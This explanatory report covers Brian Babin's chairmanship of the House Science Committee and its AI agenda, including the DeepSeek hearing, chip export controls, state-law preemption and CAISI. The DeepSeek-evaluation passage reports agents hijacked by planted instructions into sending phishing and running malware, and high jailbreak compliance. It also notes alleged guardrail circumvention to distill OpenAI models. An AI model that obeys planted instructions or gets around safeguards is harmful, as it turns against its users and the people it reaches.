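# Brian Babin's chairmanship of the House Science Committee and its AI agenda

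## How Babin became chair and what his committee can do about AI

Brian Babin, a Republican congressman from Texas, became chairman of the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology (the House Science Committee) in January 2025. That same month, President Trump began his second term and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivaled the best American ones. Babin will have held the post for two years when Democrats take control of the House in January 2027. His committee oversees civilian research and the federal agencies that fund or conduct it, including two that are central to federal policy on artificial intelligence. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, develops measurements and voluntary standards, and the National Science Foundation (NSF) pays for basic research, largely at universities.

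### The chairman and his colleagues

Babin is a dentist and Air Force veteran who first won his seat in 2014. His district, the 36th, covers much of southeastern Houston and the more rural area to the east, and it includes NASA's Johnson Space Center, the headquarters of American human spaceflight. He specialized in space in Congress, where he chaired the committee's Space and Aeronautics Subcommittee and pushed for missions to the Moon and Mars, as Cama (2024) noted in *House GOP taps Brian Babin to lead Science Committee*. On December 9, 2024, the Republican Steering Committee, the panel of party leaders and members that fills committee posts, selected him as chairman without opposition.

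The chair was vacant because House Republicans limit a member to three two-year terms as the top Republican on a committee, including terms in the minority. Frank Lucas of Oklahoma had been the committee's senior Republican since 2019, so he had to step down after only two years as chairman. COSSA's *119th Congress*, a profile of the committee from the Consortium of Social Science Associations, quotes Babin's statement on his appointment. In the competition with "Communist China", he said, falling behind "is not an option". He also wanted to clear red tape so that industry could work at "the rapid speed of innovation". He was talking about science, space and technology in general, but he later raised both themes when he discussed AI.

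Much of the AI legislation has come from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican with a master's degree in artificial intelligence. He chairs the Research and Technology Subcommittee, which handles NIST, NSF and the White House science office. His Democratic counterpart is Haley Stevens of Michigan. Zoe Lofgren of California, whose district includes part of Silicon Valley, has been the full committee's ranking member, or top Democrat, since 2023.

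### What the committee controls

House Rule X, which divides subjects among committees, gives the Science Committee legislative power over NIST, NSF, NASA, the Energy Department's civilian research, and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which coordinates research policy across the government. The Energy Department matters for AI because its national laboratories run some of the world's largest supercomputers. Rule X also gives the committee a standing duty to review all government activity involving "non-military research and development". Babin can therefore ask questions about AI research almost anywhere in the civilian government, including in agencies whose laws his committee does not write.

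Other committees have more power over the AI industry. The Appropriations Committee provides the money. The Foreign Affairs Committee handles export controls, including limits on selling advanced AI chips to China, and the Energy and Commerce Committee oversees most commercial regulation, including consumer protection. NIST is not a regulator, and companies can ignore its standards. The Science Committee therefore influences companies that build AI models mostly indirectly, by deciding what the government measures and which research programs exist.

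When Babin was selected as chair, Axios was partly right to expect him to have "significant influence" over technology policy and competition with China. Axios cited research security, the protection of federally funded science from foreign theft and influence, and his committee writes those rules. Axios also called him an important voice on funding for semiconductor factories and the tax credit for building them. He could speak on both, but the Appropriations Committee would draft the funding and the tax-writing Ways and Means Committee the credit.

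### How a chairman acts

A chairman's most visible power is over hearings. He picks the subject and the date and invites most of the witnesses, though House rules entitle the minority to call some. A hearing puts officials on the record and shows agencies and other members what the majority cares about, but it doesn't change the law. In January 2026, for example, Obernolte's subcommittee questioned Michael Kratsios, the director of OSTP, about the AI Action Plan, the administration's AI strategy of July 2025. The choice of subject can also start a debate about basic principles. COSSA observed that in the committee's early hearings under Babin, Republicans questioned how important federal funding was to research at all.

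The power to schedule a markup has more effect on legislation. A markup is the meeting at which a committee amends a bill and votes on sending it to the full House, and the sequence runs as follows:

1. A member introduces a bill, and the Speaker refers it to the committee or committees with jurisdiction.
2. The chairman decides whether to put it on the agenda. If he does nothing, the bill usually dies when the two-year Congress ends.
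3. At the markup, members offer amendments and vote. The committee has 22 Republicans and 18 Democrats, so with everyone present Babin can lose one Republican on a party-line vote and still win. If he loses two, the vote is a tie and the bill fails.
4. Party leaders decide whether the full House will take up the bill. It must then pass the Senate and get the president's signature.

The ranking member can propose amendments at the third step but has no say over the second. Members can force a bill out of committee if 218 representatives sign a petition, but they seldom succeed.

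Many science bills get through the fourth step only as part of a larger bill that Congress has to pass, such as the annual defense bill. The CREATE AI Act would write into permanent law the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a program that gives researchers access to computing power, data and tools. Its supporters failed to get it into a must-pass bill in 2024, Axios reported, and had to start again in the new Congress.

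The committee mostly writes authorizations, which are laws that create or continue a program, tell an agency what to do, and may set a ceiling on funding. An authorization provides no money. Funding requires an appropriation, a separate law that the Appropriations Committees draft, normally every year.

Congress can authorize far more money than it later provides. Suppose Babin's committee writes a bill for a NIST laboratory to test AI systems that hospitals use, authorizing $100 million a year for five years. The bill becomes law, and its sponsors announce a $500 million investment. NIST still cannot hire anyone until appropriators fund the laboratory. They have a fixed total for a group of agencies that includes NIST, NASA, NSF and the Justice Department, so any money for the laboratory has to come from something else in that total. They find $20 million in the first year and nothing in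 the next four. The $500 million was only a ceiling, so giving the laboratory $20 million neither breaks the law nor cuts a budget.

If the White House then tells NIST to hold back $5 million of the $20 million, the laboratory has $15 million to spend. Lofgren accuses the administration of doing this to real programs. In FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump’s science cuts ‘more difficult’* (2026), she described agencies "withholding money that Congress instructed them to spend" to use it for projects of their own.

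Congress also keeps paying for programs after their authorizations have run out. This is common enough that the House requires every committee to list the programs that received money in the previous year on a lapsed authorization. The Small Business Committee's oversight plan, printed in the same volume as the House Science Committee's *Authorization and Oversight Plan* (2025), describes the requirement. So a chairman can't necessarily end a program by letting its authorization expire, or save one by renewing it. He does control the instructions that authorizing laws give agencies. NIST, for example, published its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to finding and reducing the risks of AI systems, because an authorizing law had directed it to.

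A chairman can also send oversight letters asking an agency or company for documents or answers by a certain date. A recipient that refuses may face a subpoena, because House rules let a committee issue subpoenas and delegate that power to its chair. A ranking member can send the same letter but cannot issue a subpoena. On November 12, 2026, Lofgren told agencies, companies and individuals connected with the committee's oversight to preserve all their records, according to House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Notifies Agencies, Companies, and Individuals Tied to Committee Oversight* (2026). A Democratic majority can subpoena those records from January.

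### What the committee planned for AI in 2025

Every House committee must adopt an authorization and oversight plan by March 1 of a new Congress. The Science Committee's plan for 2025 and 2026 begins with the committee's creation in 1958 in response to the Soviet satellite Sputnik, and compares that moment with the present, when "global competitors seek to surpass the U.S." in research. The nine-page plan mentions AI in seven places, never for more than a couple of sentences. Three of those passages contain a fairly definite commitment.

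The committee promised to renew the National AI Initiative, which Congress created in January 2021 to coordinate AI research across federal agencies. It said it would consider "guardrails" to protect that research from foreign influence and theft. It also promised to keep overseeing NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and how the government and private companies use it. Its members wanted to understand how AI, and data centers in particular, will affect the electric grid, including the vulnerabilities that the extra load creates. The committee's other mentions of AI were more general, covering OSTP's coordination of AI work, training for skilled technical workers, and American competitiveness in emerging technologies, including AI.

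The wording was cautious. The committee "expects to reauthorize" a list of agencies and programs that includes NASA, the weather agency NOAA and the National Quantum Initiative. The National AI Initiative instead appears two pages later, among programs that the committee will renew "as appropriate". By contrast, the committee promised to "prioritize" a comprehensive NASA bill, as one would expect under a chairman with Babin's background. The plan doesn't mention NAIRR or the US AI Safety Institute, the NIST office for testing AI models that the administration renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Both later became important to the committee's AI work. Such plans are not binding, and the committee reserved the right to take up new issues, so the omissions are weak evidence of what Babin wanted, but they do suggest that AI was one item among many at the start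 of his chairmanship.

More detailed proposals had already come from the House AI Task Force, which the leaders of both parties set up in 2024 with Obernolte and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, as chairs. Its December 2024 report made 66 findings and 89 recommendations. Several fell within the Science Committee's jurisdiction: writing NAIRR into law, giving researchers more computing power, strengthening the science of AI evaluation and standards, and investing in AI education in schools. The task force could not move a bill, so it was up to the standing committees to turn its advice into law. Obernolte took on part of that work by sponsoring the CREATE AI Act and, in 2026, a bill to give CAISI a basis in law. In an opening statement that House Science Committee Republicans published for the January 2026 hearing, he said that many of the recommendations align with the AI Action Plan. He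 had reason to stress the overlap, since he had co-led the report and was speaking to the official in charge of the plan, but the two documents do overlap on NAIRR and on testing AI models.

### The end of the chairmanship

Democrats won majorities in both the House and the Senate in the midterm elections of November 3, 2026. Babin seems to have been re-elected. Ballotpedia's *Texas' 36th Congressional District election, 2026* listed him on the ballot against Rhonda Hart. The day after the vote, *Texas Republicans’ gerrymander backfires as Democrats gain ground in U.S. House delegation* (Hammann and Birenbaum, 2026) reported that Republicans had lost two of their Texas seats. These were the 15th District (Touchberry, 2026, *Democrat Bobby Pulido flips House district redrawn by Texas Republicans*) and the 23rd (Rowe, 2026, *Katy Padilla Stout wins Texas’ 23rd Congressional District race*).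 If those are the only two, Babin's 36th stayed Republican, but this is an inference from the statewide count and not a reported result for his race.

If Democrats win the House majority, Babin will lose the chair, because the majority party fills it. The Republican term limit would allow him two more terms as the committee's senior Republican. His spokesperson did not answer when FedScoop asked about his strategy or priorities under a Democratic majority.

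Lofgren is the expected successor. Two weeks before the vote, *Democrats Outline Priorities for Next Congress’ House Science Committee* (Daniel, 2026) described her as in line for the post. The morning after the vote, she announced that she would seek it (House Science Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Lofgren Announces She Will Seek Chair of House Science Committee*, 2026). She has chaired other House committees but never this one. Her first concern is the damage she says the administration has done to federal science. In *A New Top Priority for House Democrats?*, Curwood and Doering (2026) interviewed her about an agenda for January that includes the Environmental Protection Agency and climate science.

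Lofgren wants "responsible regulations" for AI that leave room for innovation. She told FedScoop that her three legislative priorities would be AI, quantum technology and fusion energy, but that politics might make AI the hardest. The limits on Babin's jurisdiction will apply to her too, so she would need the Energy and Commerce Committee to pass binding rules on AI companies. She could do more about research funding. Lofgren and Deborah Ross, a North Carolina Democrat on the committee, told FedScoop they want to write "more prescriptive" laws, which would give agencies less discretion over how they spend what Congress gives them. Trump could veto such laws, so Democrats would need either his signature or many Republican votes to override him.

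## China, DeepSeek and the case for light regulation

Babin's argument about AI is mostly about China. He set it out across two statements in the first weeks of his chairmanship and a newspaper article a year later.

### Babin's argument

The argument starts from Babin's claim in The Washington Times on February 10, 2026, that AI, like electricity, will change every part of the economy and "every dimension of our national power". Besides its companies' profits, the leading country gains the power to set the rules for the systems that other countries come to depend on. If China led, Babin argued, a government that builds censorship and surveillance into its technology would shape the systems behind the American economy, infrastructure and military.

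He also believes China is close enough to take the lead. In his opening statement of February 5, 2025, published by the House Science Committee, he said the Chinese Communist Party was pursuing plans to dominate the next generation of technology, partly by stealing American research.

Babin argued that America can win through private enterprise. Companies pay for most American research and development, and he took their growing investment as a sign that the free market rewards it. "We can't beat China by becoming them," he said. The Chinese state can direct money and people toward a technology it has chosen. On the strongest reading of Babin's argument, America's advantage is that many companies make competing bets with their own money, and a government that copied China would give that up for a method China has practiced for longer.

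Babin argues that the government should remove obstacles. In January 2025, after President Trump announced up to $500 billion of private investment in AI infrastructure, Babin said in a statement from the House Science Committee that overregulation, and even the threat of it, "only slows progress". The threat alone can deter companies because they commit to data centers years before they earn the money back. Babin repeated the point about the race with China in *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Powering America's AI Future*, for a hearing on federal permits for data centers.

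Babin supports a government role in technology. In the February 2025 statement, he credited federally funded research with laying the foundation for smartphones, GPS and the internet, and he asked Congress for "strategic investments". His first three premises support public research at least as well as they support light regulation. To make the case for light regulation, he also needs evidence that rules are holding American companies back or soon will, but in these three texts he named no rule that had done so.

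Lofgren later turned the line about becoming China against the administration. At the January 2026 hearing with Kratsios, recorded in Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2026), she pointed out that the government now owned nearly 10% of the chipmaker Intel and had stakes in rare-earth mining companies, and asked how this differed from Chinese state capital. Her question exposed a tension between Babin's free-market case and the administration he supports, but it is not an argument against the free-market case.

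### The DeepSeek hearing

Obernolte's subcommittee held its hearing "DeepSeek: A Deep Dive" on April 8, 2025. DeepSeek had released its V3 model in December 2024 and R1, a model that works through a problem in written steps before answering, on January 20, 2025. Its free app topped the download charts, and a week after R1's release the American chip designer Nvidia lost $589 billion of market value in a day. In his opening remarks, Babin called DeepSeek's models a serious threat to American leadership and security and recommended free-market policies, according to the newsletter Nimitz Tech (2025). The four witnesses agreed that China had narrowed the gap but disagreed about what the government should do.

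Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, held the views closest to Babin's. In *Submitted Statement of Adam Thierer*, Thierer (2025) wrote, "We won't beat China by copying China". He did not expect export controls or industrial policy to hold back Chinese AI. His eight-point agenda included open-source AI, more energy, foreign talent, a review of federal rules that hamper AI, and a federal law to override or pause state AI regulation.

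R Street Institute's *Testimony in Review* (2025) recounts two questions that Babin asked Thierer. Babin asked whether DeepSeek's figures for developing R1 were accurate, and Thierer answered that nobody could verify them from public data. Babin also asked whether investment or a permissive regulatory environment mattered more for American AI. Thierer said that both were necessary but that the permissive environment drives the investment.

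That second answer would supply the step Babin's argument needs. Thierer's main evidence was the 1990s, when American internet companies came to dominate. The United States regulated the internet lightly in those years and, by his account, Europe did not. The comparison is suggestive, but it can't show how much of the American lead came from lighter regulation, because the two economies also differed in venture capital and in the size of their home markets.

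Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, wanted the government to do more. Allen's testimony, *DeepSeek* (2025), gives a detailed history of how export controls on AI chips went wrong:

- In October 2022 the Biden administration barred sales to China of chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and interconnect speed, which is how fast chips exchange data. Officials assumed that Nvidia would need years to design a chip that stayed under one of the limits.
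- Nvidia instead blew fuses on finished A100 chips, which slowed the interconnect and left the processing power alone. It could legally sell the result to China as the A800. The H800 was a similar version of the newer H100.
- Officials realized by December 2022 that the rule was not working, but they did not close the gap until October 2023. Nvidia's disclosed sales to China over roughly that year exceeded $9 billion.

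The same thing happened with memory chips, Allen told the members. The government "telegraphed" new restrictions in July 2024 and imposed them in December, which gave the Chinese company Huawei time to stockpile several years' supply. Export Compliance Daily's *US Should Make Better Use of Chip Export Control Authorities* (2025) reported that he said some officials want a surprise attack, others want no attack, and they compromise on "attack without the surprise". He also wanted more money for the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that enforces the controls. Its budget, adjusted for inflation, had fallen since 2022 while its job had grown much harder.

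Allen worried less about DeepSeek than about China learning to make enough good AI chips of its own. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC expected to be able to process 50,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025. If it used all that capacity for Huawei's AI chips, it could make millions of them a year. Allen thought SMIC was unlikely to devote all of it to AI chips, because Huawei also needed the capacity for phones and other products.

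Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, which works on innovation policy, agreed with Allen about export controls. In *Written Testimony of Tim Fist*, Fist (2025) called the comparison with Sputnik "technically misleading" because the Soviets had leaped ahead with their own technology, whereas DeepSeek's best models ran on Nvidia chips and matched American models from about eight months earlier. He called export controls the main, and perhaps only, obstacle to China reaching parity. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had similarly said that his problem was the embargo on high-end chips, never money.

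Fist also wanted a team of experts, possibly at NIST, to assess foreign models before they made headlines. In January, U.S. officials had little information beyond DeepSeek's own account. (CAISI later tested DeepSeek's models.) When Babin asked about censorship, Fist confirmed that DeepSeek's model suppressed politically sensitive information.

Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University, drew lessons from DeepSeek's methods. V3 has 671 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, but saves computing power by using only 37 billion of them for each token, or piece of text. DeepSeek had published its models and much of its method for building them. Stoyanovich's testimony, *DeepSeek* (2025), recommends public funding for open research, more transparency about models and data, and stronger data protection.

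She also disliked the talk of a Cold War. Tech Policy Press' *US House Select Committee Report Accuses DeepSeek of Spying* quoted her reason, which was that people who face limits "figure out a way to do things differently, cheaper, and better". Allen's own evidence partly supports her, since many of DeepSeek's inventions suit chips with slow interconnects. But a lab with better chips can use many of the same inventions, so they do not show that the export controls helped China overall. Allen answered such doubts by asking where China's industry would have been without the controls, according to CyberScoop's *Tech experts recommend full steam ahead on US export controls for AI*.

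The two senior Democrats accepted that the country was in a race with China but disputed how to win it. Lofgren's opening statement, *DeepSeek* (2025), describes research security and targeted export controls as "necessary but insufficient". She argued that they were a defense and that the country also needed an offense, meaning the people and institutions that produce new science. Her example was Andrew Barto, who had just won the Turing Award, computing's highest honor. The NSF had funded his early work on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward. DeepSeek used a form of this method to improve its models' reasoning. She accused the administration of sabotaging that offense with its cuts to science agencies.

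Lofgren also doubted that the United States could make export controls work on its own, because foreign companies might sell China equivalent products. Allen answered that agreements with allies take a long time. He said the government could instead claim authority over foreign chipmaking tools that contain American parts, but that allies would resent this and might start designing their tools without those parts.

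Stevens used Babin's own standard of clearing obstacles for private investors against the administration, since a tariff on their equipment is also an obstacle. In her opening statement, *DeepSeek* (2025), she called China a peer competitor "only months behind" and complained that new tariffs would make data centers more expensive to build in the United States.

### What is known about how DeepSeek built its models

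In his 2026 article, Babin described R1 as "reportedly built using stolen American research and restricted semiconductor technology". The evidence that R1 was built with restricted chips is stronger than the evidence that it used stolen research, but neither is conclusive.

DeepSeek reported that training V3 took 2,788,000 hours of H800 chip time, which at an assumed $2 an hour gives the famous cost figure of $5.576 million. Allen stressed that this covers only the final pretraining run, the main stage in which a model learns from text. It leaves out the hundreds of earlier experiments, the later training, and the cost of running the model for users. The consulting firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek and its parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had spent $1.63 billion on servers. The two figures measure different things, so both could be right.

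DeepSeek seems to have been unusually efficient. Fist put V3's training cost at about a tenth of that of equivalent American models from eight months earlier. He played this down because the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls about fourfold a year across the industry. At that rate, however, costs would have fallen by a factor of only about 2.5 in eight months. The remaining factor of four is a bigger achievement than Fist implied when he described V3 as not too far off the trend.

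DeepSeek has said it trained V3 on H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023. Allen saw the model's design, which makes the most of the H800's slow interconnect, as a strong sign that this was at least partly true. But DeepSeek would have had a reason to hide any use of H100s, which Chinese companies could never buy legally. Some Chinese news reports claimed it had trained R1 on H100s.

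SemiAnalysis, citing anonymous sources, reported that the two companies had at least 10,000 H100s, 10,000 H800s, 30,000 H20s (a later chip that was legal to sell to China until April 2025) and 10,000 older A100s. Even if that is right, they could have bought five-sixths of these chips legally at one time or another, and owning H100s would not prove that DeepSeek used them for R1.

Smugglers were certainly getting Nvidia H100s into China by 2024, but the link to DeepSeek is an allegation. According to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2025), Reuters reported in February 2025 that Singapore had arrested three people accused of selling DeepSeek advanced Nvidia chips. PYMNTS's *House Select Committee Says DeepSeek Is Threat to US Security* reported that the House's bipartisan committee on China concluded that April that DeepSeek "appears to be" running on restricted chips. Nvidia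 replied that it follows export rules exactly.

A more specific accusation came after Babin's article. On February 24, 2026, Representative Bill Huizenga cited a new Reuters report that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on smuggled Blackwell chips, Nvidia's most advanced (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *South and Central Asia Subcommittee Chairman Bill Huizenga Delivers Opening Remarks*, 2026). If true, the report makes the earlier suspicions more believable, but it concerns a different model from the one Babin described.

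The closest thing to evidence of "stolen American research" is a complaint about distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. According to Claims Journal, OpenAI told the China committee that DeepSeek employees had "circumvented guardrails" to extract its models' reasoning. The committee judged it "highly likely" that DeepSeek had used unlawful techniques to copy American models. OpenAI was in a position to know, but it is a competitor. Even if its account is correct, copying the output of a commercial product is different from stealing research. DeepSeek did rely on American research, including the transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, but Google's researchers had published the design for anyone to use.

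Copying does not fully explain R1 either. Allen judged that some of DeepSeek's efficiency gains were new and others were already familiar inside American companies. How much distillation contributed, how many H100s DeepSeek had, and what R1 cost in total remain unknown, so the word "reportedly" in Babin's sentence is an important qualification.

His broader premise that China is close behind has held up better. In December 2026 the best Chinese models were still some months behind the best American ones, roughly where Fist had put DeepSeek twenty months earlier. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) reported that Moonshot, another Chinese company, had the top-ranked model among those whose weights anyone can download.

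### From China to state AI laws

At the DeepSeek hearing, Republicans also argued that blocking state AI laws could help the country compete, according to MLex's *Blocking state AI proposals debated at US House hearing on DeepSeek*. Obernolte asked Thierer about the threat from state bills, and Thierer replied that legislators had already introduced more than 900 in 2025. He proposed a moratorium, modeled on the temporary ban on discriminatory internet taxes that Congress passed in the 1990s.

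The rest of the hearing gave this idea little support. The witnesses traced DeepSeek's rise to skilled engineers, its parent company's computing experience and badly timed export controls. The case for preemption, a federal law that displaces state laws, was a prediction that state rules would later slow American companies. The number of bills is also a poor measure of the burden, since most never become law. Thierer himself praised Utah, whose legislature had studied the issue first and let companies experiment under supervision.

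House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on new state AI laws into the 2025 budget bill, but the Senate removed it before the bill became law. After that failed, Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 that told the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold federal broadband money.

At the January 2026 hearing, Lofgren called the order unconstitutional and said that Congress should not stop states from protecting people while passing nothing itself. She added that 36 state attorneys general from both parties had opposed hasty preemption, as had Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis. She also said that some California bills had gone too far, and that the governor had vetoed them with the support of the state's members of Congress. On this view, states can try out and correct rules while Congress decides what to do.

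Kratsios replied that fifty sets of rules favor the largest companies, which can afford the lawyers, over start-ups. Some Democrats also worry about complexity. Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, signed his state's broad AI law with reservations about its "complex regulatory regime" and has called for federal preemption, according to a letter from Rep. Gabe Evans's office. After the spring 2025 hearings, the R Street Institute published another objection, from Thierer, that a large state such as California can in effect regulate companies everywhere.

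Obernolte took a middle position. He told Kratsios there should be a federal "lane" and a state lane, and that Congress should set the boundary between them. Kratsios said the order already called for Congress to leave certain state laws alone, including those on child safety and a state's own use of AI.

Babin did not raise preemption in his opening statement or his questions that day, and his *Washington Times* article doesn't mention state laws. He came closer on February 18, 2026, when he and Obernolte asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates and audits for Congress, to review federal and state AI rules. In their letter (House Science Committee, 2026), they asked about both AI laws and older laws that could apply to AI. If older laws already cover the main harms, states have less need for new ones, and preemption would leave a smaller gap as long as it spared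 the older laws. The two chairmen also pointed to the difficulties that arise when states legislate before Congress has set a national framework, according to Route Fifty's *Republican lawmakers ask GAO to review current AI regulatory landscape*. Obernolte had told reporters that month that he hoped to skip a moratorium and go straight to that framework.

On March 20, the White House published a four-page plan asking Congress to preempt state AI laws it considered too burdensome and to create no new regulator, according to Roll Call's *White House AI framework calls for preemption of state laws* (2026) and PBS's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026). Babin joined Speaker Mike Johnson and three other Republican leaders in a statement promising to act on it. To "beat China in the global AI race, Congress must take action", they wrote in House Judiciary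 Committee's *House Will Work to Implement National AI Framework* (2026). Babin endorsed the plan only a month after asking GAO which laws preemption might displace. He has not said in his own words which state laws should be preempted.

Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called preemption "Big Tech's top policy priority" in Law360's *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws*. This can be consistent with Kratsios's claim about start-ups, because a large company may cope with fifty sets of rules better than its smaller rivals do and still prefer to have none.

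Obernolte then worked with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, on a compromise. *The Great American AI Act* (2026), a discussion draft dated June 2 which both their offices published, would replace state laws on the development of AI models with federal law. The same part of the bill includes transparency rules for the most advanced models, audits by independent organizations, and protection for whistleblowers. The draft partly meets Lofgren's objection, because Congress would pass its own rules while displacing those of the states. On July 23, House members introduced a separate bipartisan bill that takes up the draft's audits and transparency reports (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026).

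## The AI Action Plan and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The White House published the AI Action Plan in July 2025, six months after Babin took the chair. It assigns several jobs to agencies in his committee's jurisdiction:

- CAISI is to test frontier models, the most capable ones, for national security risks, working with the companies that build them. It is also to check Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points.
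- NIST is to revise its AI Risk Management Framework and take out references to misinformation, diversity programs and climate change.
- NSF is to put NAIRR, then a pilot program, on a lasting footing.
- NSF and the Energy Department are to build secure computing environments where researchers can use restricted federal data. A White House council is to recommend quality standards for the scientific data that developers use to train models.

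The plan provides no money and changes no law, so Congress has to act if these programs are to outlast the administration.

In a statement from the House Science Committee, Babin praised the plan for streamlining regulation, strengthening infrastructure and promoting American AI systems, and he promised legislation to advance it. He did not mention model testing.

### The January 2026 hearing

When Kratsios appeared before Obernolte's subcommittee on January 14, 2026, Babin said the administration's vision "closely aligns with the bipartisan work of this Committee", according to the House Science Committee's published text. His main evidence was the law that established the National AI Initiative. His committee had led the work on that law, and the plan gave further direction to many of the agencies that carry out the initiative. He also cited the 2024 task force's call to give researchers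 more computing power. Babin was right about research computing and model testing, which both parties had supported before Trump returned to office, but the parties had not agreed on blocking state laws.

Lofgren said that she supported the plan's goals but that it "only minimally addresses the risks of AI". Days earlier, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, had produced thousands of sexual images of people, including children, without their consent. She also cited chatbots that had encouraged users with mental health problems to commit murder or suicide. According to Lima-Strong, when she asked whether federal agencies were still paying for Grok, Kratsios answered that he had played no part in the purchase.

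Stevens objected that the administration was cutting NIST while relying on it to carry out the plan. Kratsios replied that the president's budget efforts had always treated AI as a research priority (McKenzie, 2026, *Kratsios Calls on Congress to Back Federal AI Strategy*). Even if that is true of AI research as a whole, NIST could still be short of staff.

### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

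The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute inside NIST in late 2023, shortly after Biden signed a broad executive order on AI. The institute studied how to test advanced models and wrote guidance for developers. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let it test their models before release. No law required the institute to exist, so a later president could close it.

The Science Committee tried to change that in September 2024, when it passed a bill to establish a center for evaluating the "robustness, resilience, and safety" of AI systems. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google endorsed the bill, according to the House Science Committee's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024), but that Congress ended without enacting it. Trump then revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which put the institute's future in doubt. On February 5, at the hearing where Babin warned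 against becoming like China, Obernolte said of the bill, "We're going to try again this year", according to Baksh's *Rep. Obernolte plans to reintroduce bill codifying AI Safety Institute at NIST* (2025). He introduced the new bill sixteen months later.

By then the institute had been renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a change Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced on June 3, 2025. In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed in the name of national security and promised that the old standards would no longer limit innovators, although the institute's guidance had always been voluntary.

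| | AI Safety Institute | CAISI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stated purpose | Advance the science and practice of AI safety | Serve as industry's main contact in government for testing and securing commercial AI |
| Risks | Broad, including public safety as well as national security | "Demonstrable" risks, such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons |
| Foreign models | Not a stated priority | Test adversaries' models for weaknesses, backdoors and foreign influence |
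| Work abroad | Build a network of national AI safety institutes | Oppose burdensome foreign regulation and secure American dominance of AI standards |
| Powers | Voluntary agreements and guidance | Voluntary agreements and guidance |

The renaming changed little in practice. The center stayed at NIST, continued working with the companies, and kept testing for the weapons and hacking risks that the institute had worked on. Its annual funding stayed at $10 million. The clearest additions were the tests of Chinese models and the instruction to defend American companies against foreign rules.

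At the January 2026 hearing, Babin said the Action Plan would counter Chinese threats by empowering CAISI and the Department of Homeland Security to improve the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. He also praised NIST's record of voluntary standards and "independent model evaluations that the private sector can trust". On this account, the center helps companies without restraining them, so Babin can support both the center and light regulation.

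### The DeepSeek evaluation and later work

CAISI published its first major evaluation of Chinese models in the fall of 2025. It compared three DeepSeek models (R1, an updated version called R1-0528, and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4, on 19 benchmarks. GovConExec reported that the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model. The gap was widest in software engineering and cybersecurity.

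The security results were worse for DeepSeek, according to BABL AI's *U.S. Evaluation Finds China's DeepSeek AI Models Lagging, Risky*. Agents built on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely as American ones to follow malicious instructions planted in their material. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails and ran malware. In tests of jailbreaking, or tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models did.

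The jailbreaking result matters most to businesses that use DeepSeek's model as it comes, since anyone who downloads the weights can remove the safeguards altogether. R1-0528 was also a few months older than GPT-5. CAISI found one American model that matched DeepSeek's best and cost 35% less on average. That casts doubt on DeepSeek's reputation for low prices, but it doesn't show that American models are cheaper in general.

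CAISI doesn't depend on the companies it tests, but it answers to a commerce secretary with a stake in the results, and its mission includes promoting American technology abroad. Lutnick, the secretary, said the DeepSeek findings showed "why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". These interests don't make the measurements wrong, though buyers in other countries may still want a separate evaluation. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* also reported the less welcome fact that DeepSeek's products were helping Chinese models spread quickly around the world.

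Obernolte praised the evaluation at the January hearing. It partly met Fist's call for the government to assess foreign models, though it came more than eight months after R1's release.

More recently, CAISI has moved into standards for AI agents. NIST lists an initiative meant to ensure that AI can act securely for its users and that different systems can work together. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order establishing voluntary federal reviews of new frontier AI, as Mollenkamp reported for CQ Roll Call. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* noted that frontier developers already worked with CAISI on tests before release.

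This cooperation may not last. CNAS (2025), a national security think tank in Washington, warned that voluntary information-sharing would probably be insufficient as companies have more to lose from transparency. A company has the least reason to volunteer a model for testing when it expects a bad result or fears that the delay would help a rival.

### The ten bills of June 2026

On June 25, 2026, Babin held a markup of ten AI bills, and the House Science Committee approved all of them. The vote counts below are from the committee's page on the markup.

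| Bill | What it would do | Vote |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI-Ready Federal Data Guidelines Act (H.R. 9341) | Have NIST write guidelines for preparing federal data for AI training | 29–0 |
| AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363) | Establish CAISI in law | 29–0 |
| CREATE AI Act (H.R. 2385) | Establish NAIRR in law | 29–0 |
| NSF AI Education Act (H.R. 5351) | Fund scholarships, fellowships and training in AI | 33–0 |
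| LIFT AI Act (H.R. 5584) | Support AI literacy in schools | 34–1 |
| READ AI Models Act (H.R. 6461) | Develop voluntary templates for documenting models | 35–0 |
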